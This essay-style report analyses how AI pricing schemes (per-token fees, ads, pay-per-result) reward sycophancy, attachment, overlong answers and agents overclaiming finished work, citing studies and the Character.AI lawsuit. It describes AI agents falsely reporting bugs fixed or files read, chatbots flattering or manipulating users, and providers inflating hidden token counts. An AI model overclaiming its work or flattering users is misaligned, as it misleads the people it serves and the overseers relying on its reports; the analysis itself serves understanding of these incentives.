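Many developers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this the standard way to price commercial language models and say that leading reasoning models cost tens of dollars per million tokens.

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, model the provider's side of the transaction. Leaving out the cost of any scheme to misreport, it comes to:

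profit = price per token × tokens reported − cost per token × tokens generated

A provider that bills by the token and reports its count honestly earns the price minus the cost on every additional token. The customer cares about the text and gets nothing from a higher count. A longer answer, or longer reasoning before it, therefore earns the provider more even if a shorter one would have been just as useful.

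A developer that charges by usage can also earn more when its model makes mistakes. Suppose a coding agent costs the customer $10 per million tokens and costs the developer $4. It uses 500,000 tokens on a bug and reports that the bug is fixed, for a bill of $5 and a profit of $3. The bug is still there, so the programmer sends the agent back, and it uses another 300,000 tokens to fix it. The developer makes another $1.80, so its total profit is 60% higher than if the agent had succeeded the first time. In the coding sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, users typically needed a few more turns after a false claim, and a developer that charges by the token could bill for all of them.

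The loss from a customer leaving would quickly exceed this gain. At these prices, a programmer who spends $100 a month brings in $60 of profit a month, so if she leaves one month earlier, the developer loses as much as it earned from 33 such repairs. She can also see her total bill and try a rival. But bugs vary widely, so she may not know whether $8 was a lot to fix this one.

Under usage fees, skipped work reduces revenue, since the developer can't honestly bill for contracts the agent never read. These fees therefore give a developer some reason to make its agents thorough, but also a reason to let them do more than the job needs, which is overtreatment.

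Under per-token pricing, flattery earns almost nothing directly. At $10 per million tokens, a 40-token compliment brings in 0.04 cents, so it is profitable only if the user comes back more often. An attached user who talks for hours would be more valuable, but the running bill also gives that user a reason to stop. If a companion app rents another company's model by the token and charges its own users a flat fee, long conversations would cost the app money and bring in revenue for the model's supplier.

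### Bills that customers cannot check

Customers who pay by the token usually can't confirm how many tokens the model used. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the provider shows the customer only a summary. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation, which states that reasoning tokens are not visible but "are billed as output tokens". In the paper's example, a single request used 2,624 of them. *CoIn* (2025) notes that hidden tokens often far outnumber those in the answer. With agents, the number of internal calls is also hidden, and *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns that a provider could inflate that too.

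A provider that charges by the token can overcharge even when the customer can see the text. Artola Velasco and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could claim that the model used four ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus") and charge twice as much, and the customer could not prove otherwise. Requiring providers to disclose the probabilities behind each token would make the most profitable false count very hard to find, but the researchers still found false counts that looked plausible and made money.

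One proposed remedy is to charge by the character instead of by the token, because a customer can count the characters in an answer. The provider would then have no reason to misreport how the model split up a word. It would still have a reason to make answers long, and customers still couldn't count the characters in reasoning that it keeps hidden.

An outside auditor may also be unable to tell whether a provider has overstated usage. Hoque and colleagues tested three proposed auditing methods, including CoIn, against a simulated dishonest provider. In the most permissive case, the provider could overstate the amount of hidden reasoning by an average of 1,469% without detection, enough to turn an honest $100 bill into one for about $1,569. Even when the customer could read all the reasoning, the provider could overstate the amount by about 51%. The methods failed because they relied on evidence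 the provider supplied. The researchers recommend using evidence the provider doesn't control, such as cryptographic proof of the computation or a third party's rerun of the request.

This work shows what a dishonest provider could do without being caught, but it is not evidence that any company has padded a bill. Needlessly long answers are the more likely problem, because a provider can produce them without lying.

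### Advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, for American adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. The ads appear below ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for businesses, advertisers bid in an auction and pay either for views or for valid clicks. OpenAI suggests a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click.

A free user's message used to only cost OpenAI money, but now it can also carry an ad. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reports that in November ChatGPT began showing ads while users waited for it to create an image, so even waiting time can bring in revenue. Free users can turn ads off, but OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that they then get fewer messages a day.

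Advertising still brings in little per user. In August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion and more than 1 billion weekly users. That is less than $1 a year per user, although the average includes subscribers who see no ads and people in countries where OpenAI had not yet introduced them. A subscriber on a $20 monthly plan pays that much in a day and a half. But the advertising business is growing. By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had used ChatGPT Ads, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

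The revenue from a long conversation depends on what advertisers pay for. When they pay for views, a user who chats for three hours is valuable because OpenAI can put ads under more answers. When they pay for clicks, that user may earn OpenAI nothing, while someone who spends five minutes comparing mattresses could earn it a few dollars. OpenAI sold only views at first. By August, most campaigns were billed by the click or aimed for outcomes such as purchases, which weakens the incentive to lengthen conversations and strengthens the incentive to be involved when people decide what to buy.

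OpenAI's ad policies list loneliness, grief and relationship distress under "personal vulnerability", apparently as contexts to keep free of ads, so users' attachment to ChatGPT may bring in less ad revenue than one might expect. But a man who talks to ChatGPT every evening because he is lonely may also ask it for a recipe, and it can show him an ad then.

Before the ads started, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads do not influence answers, that the company puts trust ahead of revenue, and that "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". Sam Altman had been more doubtful in 2024, when he called ads a "last resort" and said they "fundamentally misalign" users' incentives with the company's, according to Tubefilter (2026).

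Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked on how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned over ads in ChatGPT, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In a New York Times essay quoted in *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*, she cited reporting that OpenAI already optimized for daily active users, "likely by encouraging the model to be more flattering and sycophantic".

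Her concern is reasonable, because OpenAI could keep its promise about time spent and still train ChatGPT to bring people back every day. But the word "likely" indicates an inference, and the most flattering versions of GPT-4o came out almost a year before the ads, so ads can't explain them. OpenAI also cut back ChatGPT's teasers a month after the ads began, even though more messages would have made room for more ads.

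OpenAI reported in March that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but it gave no figures. Trust metrics could also miss flattery, since participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues trusted the flattering model more.

Advertisers also have to rely on the seller's count. OpenAI's *Advertising Terms* (2026) base fees on OpenAI's own measurements, do not guarantee that clicks come from humans, and let OpenAI decide whether to grant a credit in a dispute. Advertisers are better placed than token customers, though, because they can check the bill against visits and sales on their own websites. Some have evidently done so, since MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that agencies had been complaining that the ads weren't performing.

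This pressure makes OpenAI improve its ads rather than its answers. An advertiser who sells kitchen tiles has no reason to complain that ChatGPT overpraised the customer's plans for a new kitchen. The Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC similarly argues that advertisers are a second customer with "the real money" and that a developer may start serving them instead of its users.

### Pay-per-result

Some companies charge only when an AI agent achieves a result. Intercom, which sells a customer service agent called Fin, charges businesses 99 cents for each "resolution". Stripe, which handles the billing, describes this as matching the price to the value customers receive.

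The incentive under pay-per-result pricing depends largely on how a result is defined. Intercom counts a resolution if the customer confirms that Fin's last answer was satisfactory, or if the customer "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance", which it calls an assumed resolution. Assumed resolutions can therefore include customers who gave up as well as those who got what they needed.

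Suppose 1,000 people contact a shop through Fin. Of these, 300 confirm that it helped, 400 leave without asking for more help, and 300 ask for a person. The shop pays $693 for 700 resolutions, which are the first two groups. If 100 of the people who left had given up, the shop pays $99 for conversations that didn't help them.

This arrangement rewards overclaiming. If an agent wrongly tells a customer that her refund is on its way, she has no reason to ask for a person, and her silence counts as success. She will notice when the money doesn't arrive. According to a forum user in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), Intercom cancels the charge if she reopens the same conversation, even in a later billing period. The user also asked about customers who return another way, such as by phone, since the system might not connect the two contacts.

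In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a business customer posting as bosbeest argued that a conversation should not count as resolved if a member of staff had to step in afterward. Intercom had said at an event that it would not bill for such cases, but it corrected itself in the thread, explaining that it bills when the end user gets an answer and doesn't ask for further help. Intercom set out its rule openly and its customers are arguing about it in public, so this is a dispute over what counts as resolved rather than hidden overcharging.

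Confirmed resolutions can also be misleading. SparrowDesk, which sells a similar agent, counts "Thank you" as confirmation if no more messages follow within 24 hours, but many people say thank you to end a useless conversation. A friendly, reassuring agent may get more thanks, so flattery could raise revenue slightly. Encouraging attachment brings in no extra revenue, because once a resolution is counted, more conversation only adds costs.

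Intercom also charges for sorting potential buyers. A business pays $9.99 when Fin decides that a prospect meets its criteria and 99 cents when Fin decides that the prospect doesn't, so Intercom earns about ten times as much from a yes. But a salesperson who calls the prospect will soon find out whether the yes was right, so overly generous judgments would be hard to hide.

### When the payer is not the user

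A shop pays for Fin, but the people who use it are the shop's customers. They can notice a wrong answer, but only the shop can cancel, so a fault costs the developer money only if the shop hears about it from them.

An employer who buys 200 subscriptions can put much more pressure on a developer than one annoyed subscriber can. It may have specialists test the product before it buys, and if it leaves, the developer loses all 200 subscriptions. It also doesn't enjoy the compliments the chatbot gives its staff. But it rarely sees their conversations, and an employee who hands in an agent's report as finished work has little reason to tell the boss that the agent may have skipped half the files.

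When a parent pays for a teenager's companion app, the child is the one who is attached to the companion, so canceling doesn't hurt the parent in the same way. But the parent may not know what the child and the companion talk about, and the child has a good reason not to tell them.

Having someone other than the user pay helps most against faults that users enjoy, provided the payer finds out about them. It helps less against faults that are hard to see, because the payer sees even less of the evidence than the user does. Advertising protects users least, because the advertiser has no stake in whether the answer was good.

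The table compares what each behavior could earn under each way of charging. To show that a company had acted on one of these incentives, outsiders would need its internal records or a comparison of the same product under two pricing plans.

| | Flat subscription | Usage fee | Advertising | Pay-per-result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What brings in money** | Months subscribed | Tokens processed | Ad views and clicks | Results that meet the definition |
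| **Flattery** | Pays if pleased users stay longer | Pays only if people use the product more | Pays through return visits, and perhaps through trust | Pays a little if pleased customers confirm results |
| **Attachment** | Pays through longer stays, minus the cost of heavy use | Pays through long conversations, until the bill puts users off | Pays through views more than clicks, with limits on ads in sensitive conversations | Doesn't pay, since extra conversation only adds costs |
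| **Overclaiming** | Saves computing costs until the customer notices | Loses revenue on skipped work but earns it on repairs | Has little direct effect | Pays in full until someone checks or complains |

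## What makes the same behavior a defect in one product and a growth driver in another

How a developer charges determines what it can earn when its chatbot flatters someone or its agent skips a file. Whether the developer profits overall also depends on the customers it loses. The formula below combines these gains and losses, using invented numbers for illustration. No company is known to use it.

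change in profit per user = g − (d × a × x × m) − k

- **g** is the revenue the behavior brings in, plus any computing cost it saves.
- **d** is the chance that the user notices the fault.
- **a** is the chance that a user who notices it blames the product.
- **x** is the chance that a user who blames the product leaves.
- **m** is the margin the developer loses when a user leaves.
- **k** is the expected outside cost per user, such as a lawsuit or a fine.

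Multiplying d, a and x gives the share of users who leave because of the fault. The three chances correspond to the noticing, attribution and exit links in the car repair example.

In a hypothetical companion app, g is $5, d is 0.2, a is 0.5, x is 0.1, m is $70 and k is $1. One user in 100 leaves over the behavior, which costs the company an average of $0.70 across all users. After subtracting that loss and the outside cost, k, the company gains $3.30 per user.

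For a hypothetical business coding tool, g is also $5, but d is 0.8, a is 0.9, x is 0.3, m is $500 and k is zero. About 22 in 100 customers leave, which costs the company an average of $108 per customer, for a net loss of $103 each.

The table shows how far each number would have to move, with the others unchanged, to reverse the result.

| | Companion app | Gain becomes a loss if | Coding tool | Loss becomes a gain if |
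|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | $5 | below $1.70 | $5 | above $108 |
| d | 20% | no value is enough | 80% | below 3.7% |
| a | 50% | no value is enough | 90% | below 4.2% |
| x | 10% | above 57% | 30% | below 1.4% |
| m | $70 | above $400 | $500 | below about $23 |
| k | $1 | above $4.30 | $0 | already zero |

If every user of the companion app noticed the behavior, the company would still gain $0.50 per user, because most would stay. The behavior would lose money only if users became much more willing to leave or the outside cost more than quadrupled.

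The coding tool is different because each customer is worth so much that losing one in 100 wipes out the $5. But the developer would profit from the fault if hardly anyone noticed it.

Averages can also understate the loss from a fault. Suppose half of a tool's customers are worth $900 each and always notice the fault, while the other half are worth $100 each and never do. The average customer is worth $500 and the average chance of noticing is 50%, but the loss is 80% higher than those averages imply. For companion apps, averages may overstate the loss, because the most attached users are worth the most and are the least likely to leave.

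An A/B test can reveal g within weeks, but a customer may take months to notice a fault and cancel. A manager who looks only at the test could therefore see the $5 and miss the $108.

### Agreement in a companion and in a code reviewer

Suppose a man shows a short story to his AI companion, Mia, and she calls it wonderful. A programmer shows her code to an AI reviewer, which calls it excellent. Both the story and the code have serious problems.

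The man may never find out that his story is weak, because it stays on his phone and nothing depends on it. But the programmer's code has to run, and if it crashes that evening, her team can find the approval in the project's records and blame the reviewer. Her employer, which pays for the tool, got no pleasure from the compliment and has little reason to keep paying.

However, the reviewer's flattery could persist on questions that take longer to settle. If the programmer asks whether to rewrite the company's billing system and the AI praises the idea, two years may pass before anyone knows the rewrite was a mistake. By then, people may blame the budget or the manager. The reviewer's developer can therefore face much more pressure to make it find crashes than to make it give honest advice about plans.

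Users who notice flattery also disagree about whom to blame for it. Noshin and colleagues found that many Reddit users considered ChatGPT's sycophancy a deliberate business decision to keep people engaged. Others thought users were responsible, because the chatbot adapts to people who like validation. Someone who blames other users has less reason to hold the flattery against the company.

### Attachment in an entertainment app and in a wellness app

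People use an entertainment app because they enjoy a character's company, so an attached user is a satisfied customer, at least for now. A wellness app promises that people will feel better. If a user becomes dependent on the app and stays just as lonely, the app has failed at its stated purpose.

Whether that failure costs the developer money depends on who pays and what they measure. Suppose a university buys a wellness app for its students, and the developer earns $70 per student. The university surveys students about loneliness and dependence, and there is a 10% chance that it will cancel because of the results. The expected loss is $7 per student, ten times the loss from individual users in the companion example. With the same $5 gain and $1 outside cost, the developer now loses $3 per student from attachment.

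If the students pay for the app themselves and nobody surveys them, the developer can profit from their attachment as an entertainment company does. Calling the product a wellness app may increase the developer's legal risk, but it doesn't make lonely students more likely to cancel.

### Overclaiming with and without automatic tests

A coding agent that falsely reports fixing a bug may be caught within two minutes if the customer's system automatically tests every change. An agent that falsely reports reading 100 contracts may never be caught if nobody opens the files.

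If the coding tool's other numbers stay the same, reducing the chance of noticing from 80% to 2% turns the $103 loss into a $2.30 gain. The agent could be equally dishonest in both jobs, even with the same customer.

Automatic tests catch only what they cover. A test run on the wrong version can also pass and hide a false report, as happened in one session Yang and colleagues studied.

Customers who check an agent's work may also protect those who don't. Suppose a tenth of the agent's jobs have automatic tests and the rest are like the contract review. The average chance that a customer notices an overclaim is then 9.8%, and overclaiming loses the developer about $8 per customer. If the developer can't make the agent honest in only one kind of job, a few careful customers could force an improvement for everyone. This wouldn't work if the developer could easily adjust the agent's behavior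 for each product.

### One model with different instructions

Developers can make one model much more agreeable just by changing its standing instructions. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions and with each of three sets. They instructed it to put accuracy ahead of agreement in the first, to be supportive and criticize gently in the second, and to agree even at the expense of the facts in the third.

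Researchers first asked the model ordinary questions that gave no sign of what the user believed. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

| Instructions | Correct on ordinary questions | Correct after pressure, in a separate test |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| None | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Be supportive | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Put agreement first | 53.6% | 8.7% |

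A business that tested these versions with ordinary questions would see almost no difference. It would have to argue with them to find out which one gave in.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day workweek, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, people rated the accurate version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version without special instructions. This suggests that frankness may lower users' satisfaction with a consumer product and their trust in it. But people had about the same number of exchanges with each version, so there was no sign that the ratings affected usage. The instructions also changed the chatbot's tone, which participants may have disliked more than its independence.

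In a second study, 198 people used the versions to get feedback on emails they had written. The final emails did not differ detectably in quality, perhaps because they were easy to write. An employer who looked only at the finished emails would have no reason to pay more for the accurate version.

These experiments show that a company could use one model to sell a frank product to businesses and an agreeable one to consumers, but not that any company does. MiniMax built a separate model for its companion apps, and OpenAI lets users choose a warmer personality, but neither has published how often its products agree with users who are wrong.

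There is also no good public evidence on which faults make business buyers leave. The businesses that complained about Fin and ChatGPT's ads objected to their bills and results. That fits the idea that buyers care about what they can measure, but two examples aren't enough to show how often they leave over flattery or false reports.

### How much flattery is too much?

The gain from flattery does not necessarily keep growing as a chatbot becomes more flattering. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and, in most cases, then discussed the decision with either an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one.

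The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, as 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot again, although that difference could be due to chance.

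These differences are tiny, but they go against the idea that users always want more flattery. The choice of model mattered more. Participants were about 5 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if they had used GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o.

Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to a sycophantic AI, but they compared it with one that disagreed. The results are consistent if people like some agreement but tire of too much. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be near users' "bliss point", the level they like best. Naveed and Fain's results also support this explanation, since people liked the default more than the accurate version but did not like the more flattering versions any better.

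If so, a company can profit from making a blunt chatbot more agreeable and then lose money by going further. The most profitable level may still harm users. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot drew people away from their initial leanings and made their answers more accurate on questions with a correct answer, apparently because it raised enough useful points to outweigh its bias. The more sycophantic version had no clear overall effect on people's leanings, so the extra flattery seems to have removed a benefit.

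Most of these tasks had little to do with users' relationships or self-image. People may want more agreement about a quarrel with a sister than about a stock forecast.

HH, the ChatGPT version that won OpenAI's tests and failed in public, shows how quickly the calculation can change. Suppose flattery earns $2 per user, each user is worth $160, 90% of those who notice the flattery blame the product, and 5% of those who blame it leave. The company gains $0.56 per user if 20% notice, but loses $4.48 per user if public mockery raises that share to 90%. OpenAI reversed the update within days, so embarrassment may have mattered more to it than cancellations.

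Companion apps' responses to goodbyes show that users may notice manipulation without wanting to quit. In De Freitas's experiments, curiosity hooks and coercion both kept people chatting. People recognized the hooks as manipulative, but only coercion made them want to quit. If even a tenth of coercion's 28-point effect on the intention to quit became real cancellations, the app would lose an average of about $2 per user, assuming a margin of $70 per user. The hook had no such cost, so it would be profitable even if it earned only a few cents.

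### When users know what they are getting

A woman might create a fictional character who adores her singing, and enjoy the praise even though she knows the character would praise anyone. The developer doesn't seem to have done anything wrong, because misalignment-like behavior has to work against the user's interest. A novel or a love song can also give someone pleasure without giving them an honest opinion.

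The profit formula does not distinguish this case from a harmful one, because a gain of $3.30 may come from people who know what they are buying or from people who mistake flattery for a fair assessment. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers also have trouble distinguishing sycophancy from personalization, which means adapting a chatbot to its user. One research team changed its term from "sycophancy" to "agreeableness bias" between two versions of the same paper.

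A useful test is to tell users plainly what the chatbot does and show them an alternative. If they switch, the company was profiting from their ignorance, but if they stay, they may prefer the chatbot's behavior. The blind comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that some people want understanding more than advice.

But staying doesn't prove that users have an informed preference, as the goodbyes showed, because people can recognize manipulation and still respond to it. Users may also be unable to foresee the downsides. Someone who chooses an agreeable chatbot probably doesn't expect to become a little less satisfied with her friends, as participants did over three weeks in another study by Ibrahim and colleagues.

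Knowing about flattery may not fully protect people from false beliefs either. The Decoder describes a formal analysis by researchers at MIT and the University of Washington in which a flattering chatbot could lead even a perfectly rational user into a delusional spiral, and educating users did not fully solve the problem. The analysis used a theoretical user, so it doesn't measure how often this happens to real ones.

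What the user agreed to also matters. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for AI models that serve users' well-being, warns that models can learn to confuse emotional support with endorsement of what the user believes. A man who selects a "friendly" personality has asked for a certain tone, not for assurance that his bakery will break even in three months. However, someone who has already decided to run a marathon can reasonably ask for encouragement without another discussion of whether it is a good idea.

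Finally, the user needs a real choice. Noshin and colleagues found that some people thought ChatGPT's customization options made it less intelligent. If turning off flattery also makes a chatbot worse at other things, leaving it on is weak evidence that the user wants flattery.

An adult can make a strong case that nothing is wrong with a fictional character's praise if they knowingly asked for it, can easily stop it, and do not rely on it for facts. The case is much weaker when the praise guides a decision, especially one that affects somebody else.

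People still disagree about when sycophancy is a defect. Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy are not convinced that the case against it is complete and are running an experiment on how people respond to different levels of it.

### Does more competition help?

Competition makes it easier for a dissatisfied user to leave, which raises x. It can also raise g, because a company that stays frank may lose customers to a more flattering rival.

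In the unchecked contract review, overclaiming earned the developer $2.30 per customer. If new rivals raise the chance that a dissatisfied customer leaves from 30% to 50%, the gain falls to $0.50. But customers may also prefer whichever agent claims to have read everything. If that preference also raises overclaiming revenue from $5 to $8, the gain becomes $3.50, so competition has made the problem worse.

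Researchers have studied this question with formal models, and their answers depend largely on what they assume users can see.

#### When providers' biases cancel out

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of a doctor who uses AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Every sponsor wants patients to get well, but each also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. The doctor can do well even though no single system shares her goals, because each is biased toward a different drug.

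The main condition is that some combination of the providers' goals comes close to the user's goal:

user's benefit ≈ w₁ × (provider 1's benefit) + w₂ × (provider 2's benefit) + … + a constant

The weights w₁, w₂ and so on cannot be negative. Suppose there are two drugs, and each sponsor values the patient's health plus one point if the doctor prescribes its drug. The average of their goals is the patient's health plus half a point whichever drug the doctor prescribes, so the bias disappears.

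In one version of the model, the doctor evaluates every system and then uses the best one. Collina and colleagues prove that in equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing only its own strategy, she does about as well as she would with a system that fully shared her goals.

Flattery may not meet this condition. If every provider values the user's benefit plus return visits, any average of their goals still includes return visits. Differences in pricing could cancel out part of the bias, since a provider that charges a flat fee loses money on extra messages and one that sells ad views gains from them, but both want the user to come back.

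The doctor also has to be able to tell which system serves her best, which a manager can't do if she can't tell whether an agent read her contracts.

#### When providers treat users differently

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the same group's theory to many users. It compares providers that can tailor an AI to each user with providers that must offer everyone the same one. Under a similar condition on the providers' goals, competition serves every user well if providers can personalize. If they can't, users in some cases learn almost nothing useful, because a provider may withhold information to avoid an outcome it dislikes for some users, even though this hurts the rest.

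Williams and colleagues found a reason to be less optimistic about personalization. Their chatbot learned to mislead only the few simulated users who rewarded it for doing so. The two results differ because Collina and colleagues assume that users choose whatever is best for them, while Williams and colleagues included users who gave harmful answers high ratings.

#### When the user has to spot a bluff

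*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) studies a user who compares answers from two chatbots. One chatbot has the answer and the other is guessing, but the user can't tell which is which. Each is rewarded only when the user chooses it.

Suppose the right answer could be anything from −1 to 1, and the user's hunch may be off by up to 0.5 in either direction. If the guessing chatbot answers 0, that fits her hunch half the time, compared with only a quarter of the time if it answers 1. This creates an incentive to give safe answers in the middle, which Hörner and Onuchic treat as a form of sycophancy.

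The user can remove this incentive to play safe by choosing the more extreme answer whenever both answers fit her hunch. In the resulting equilibrium, the informed chatbot tells the truth, the other gains nothing by playing safe, and she picks the informed one about 79% of the time. If she tossed a coin between plausible answers instead, the incentive would return.

Reputation can also lead a chatbot to give safe answers again. If the user starts out 80% sure that one chatbot is the informed one, but that chatbot is actually guessing, it will keep its answers within the middle quarter of the range. A trusted market leader might therefore have more reason to give safe answers than an unknown rival.

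This result is hopeful for side-by-side comparisons, but real users may not follow the rule. People tend to prefer answers that match what they already believe, according to research cited by Shapira and colleagues. The user in the theory also wants only to find the informed chatbot, whereas someone who wants to feel better about a quarrel may choose the flattering answer on purpose.

#### When sellers describe their own work

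*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) presents another economic model, closer to overclaiming, in which platforms compete to supply recommendations and report how good their own options are. A new platform helps the user only if it has a better option than the existing platforms. If the best current option is worth 7 points to the user, a new platform with an option worth 9 can add 2 points, while a new platform with an option worth 6 adds nothing.

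Exaggerated reports can cancel out that benefit by leading the user to the wrong option. If nobody checks whether the reports are credible, all the platforms can keep exaggerating because none would gain by stopping alone. Feedback on what users experience limits the loss. It works for a film, which users can judge after watching, but poorly for a contract they haven't read.

#### Is there a race toward flattery?

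Older research on media and online platforms is also divided. Hörner and Onuchic describe work by Gentzkow and Shapiro in which news companies pander to their audience's beliefs, especially when the audience has few other ways to check the news. In work by Perego and Yuksel, competition leads outlets to specialize and increases disagreement.

*Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (2022) adds that competition can help or hurt users when a service improves by collecting their data. A company with more users has more data and may offer a better service, so dividing users among rivals can make each service worse.

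An addictive rival can help another company's users. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) describes a hypothetical competitor to Instagram that switches to addictive content. People spend longer on the rival app per visit but open it less often. Instagram may respond by showing fewer ads. A chatbot company facing such a rival might instead respond with more flattery.

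*Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (2024) reports that legal scholars disagree about what causes manipulative design. Some blame a lack of alternatives, while others argue that fierce competition forces companies to exploit users or lose to rivals that will. El and Zou take the second view of AI and warn of a "race to the bottom". In their simulations, misleading claims often increased even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

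There is little sign so far that competition is making models more flattering in general. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but this imbalance showed no statistically significant increase among models released since 2024, a period of growing competition. The comparison covered only first replies about economic and social decisions, so flattery could have changed differently in companion apps and in conversations about personal conflicts.

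## Lawsuits, regulation and publicity as delayed costs

Customers may stay with an app that harms them, and rivals may copy it, but outsiders can still make the developer pay. A mother can sue over a chatbot her son loved, and a regulator can fine a company whose users have no complaints. Lawsuits and fines can therefore discipline a company when the market doesn't, but they usually come long after it has made its design decisions.

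### What delay and doubt do to a cost

Suppose a companion app can earn an extra $4 million by making its characters clingier, and a lawsuit over the change would cost $20 million. If the lawsuit were certain and immediate, the change would be a terrible idea. In practice, the company has to estimate what a possible future lawsuit costs it today:

expected cost today = q × L / (1 + r)^t

Here q is the chance that the company has to pay, L is the amount, t is the number of years until it pays, and r is the yearly rate at which it discounts future money. With a 20% chance of paying, the expected cost is $4 million, which equals the gain. If payment is also three years away and the company discounts at 15% a year, the expected cost in today's money is about $2.6 million, so the clingier characters are profitable.

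The company may also run short of money before the case ends. If it has only $10 million left when it loses, it can't pay the other $10 million it owes, and the expected cost today falls to about $1.3 million.

Uncertainty also makes it harder to know what to fix. Engineers can see from an A/B test which version lost users, but a lawsuit may combine complaints about emotional manipulation, sexual content, missing age checks and poor crisis responses, and can be settled without establishing which of these problems caused the harm. The company may then make whichever change is easiest to defend, such as adding age checks.

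Publicity can work much faster than lawsuits or regulation. Public ridicule led OpenAI to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days. But outsiders have to see the behavior first, and private chatbot conversations often become public only after serious harm has occurred.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. According to *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026), her main allegations were that the company had failed to stop her son from forming a relationship with a chatbot that made him withdraw from his family, and had not responded adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm.

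So the alleged defect was largely attachment and the lack of safeguards around it. Associated Press' *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reports that, in screenshots, the chatbot told him it loved him and urged him to "come home" to it shortly before he died. The screenshots are evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but no court decided whether its design caused his death.

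In May 2025, the judge refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds and allowed product-liability claims over defects in the app, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. This gave other families a way to challenge a chatbot's design as a product defect. But at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she did not decide whether the app was defective.

In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, so a competitor deciding how clingy to make its characters can't look up what the alleged mistake cost Character.AI.

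### Character.AI stops minors from chatting

Character.AI changed its product before it settled. On October 29, 2025, a year after Garcia sued, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). It first limited minors to two hours of chat a day, then reduced the limit until the ban took full effect on November 25. It also introduced age checks that combined its own models with outside tools. Minors could still use other features, including games and interactive stories.

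The ban affected a fairly small share of known users. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports about 20 million monthly users, around 10% of them under 18. State attorneys general later said that 2.1 million of the 21.6 million American accounts created by March 2025 had a declared age under 18, a similar share. They argued that the company had probably misclassified many other minors as adults.

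The next table gives the best available figures from before and after the ban. The 2025 revenue comes from PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*, and the later user count comes from Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports the computing costs from the chief executive's court declaration.

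| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Active users | About 20 million a month | About 12 million in October 2026 |
| Monthly revenue | About $2.5 million in mid-2025 | $5.3 million in August 2026 |
| Monthly computing cost | $10 million on average in 2025 | $7 million on average, January to August 2026 |

Usage appears to have fallen by 40% while revenue doubled. The ban was probably not the only cause. If 2 million users were minors, removing all of them would explain only a quarter of the 8 million lost users. Character.AI was also adding advertisements, limiting usage and switching to cheaper models, any of which could have driven adults away. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because Mint doesn't define an active user and the states were still citing more than 20 million monthly users in October 2026.

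Monthly advertising revenue rose by about $2 million over roughly the same period, which accounts for most of the $2.8 million increase. Revenue might have grown faster without the ban, but no one outside the company can tell.

The ban may even have saved Character.AI money. Before it, the company spent about 50 cents a month on computing for each user and earned about 12 cents. Losing 2 million average users would have cut monthly revenue by $250,000 and monthly computing costs by up to $1 million. Teenagers are not average users, and some computing costs don't depend on how many people chat. Still, a company that loses money on most conversations gives up little by ending some, so the case is weak evidence that legal pressure can make a company abandon a profitable behavior.

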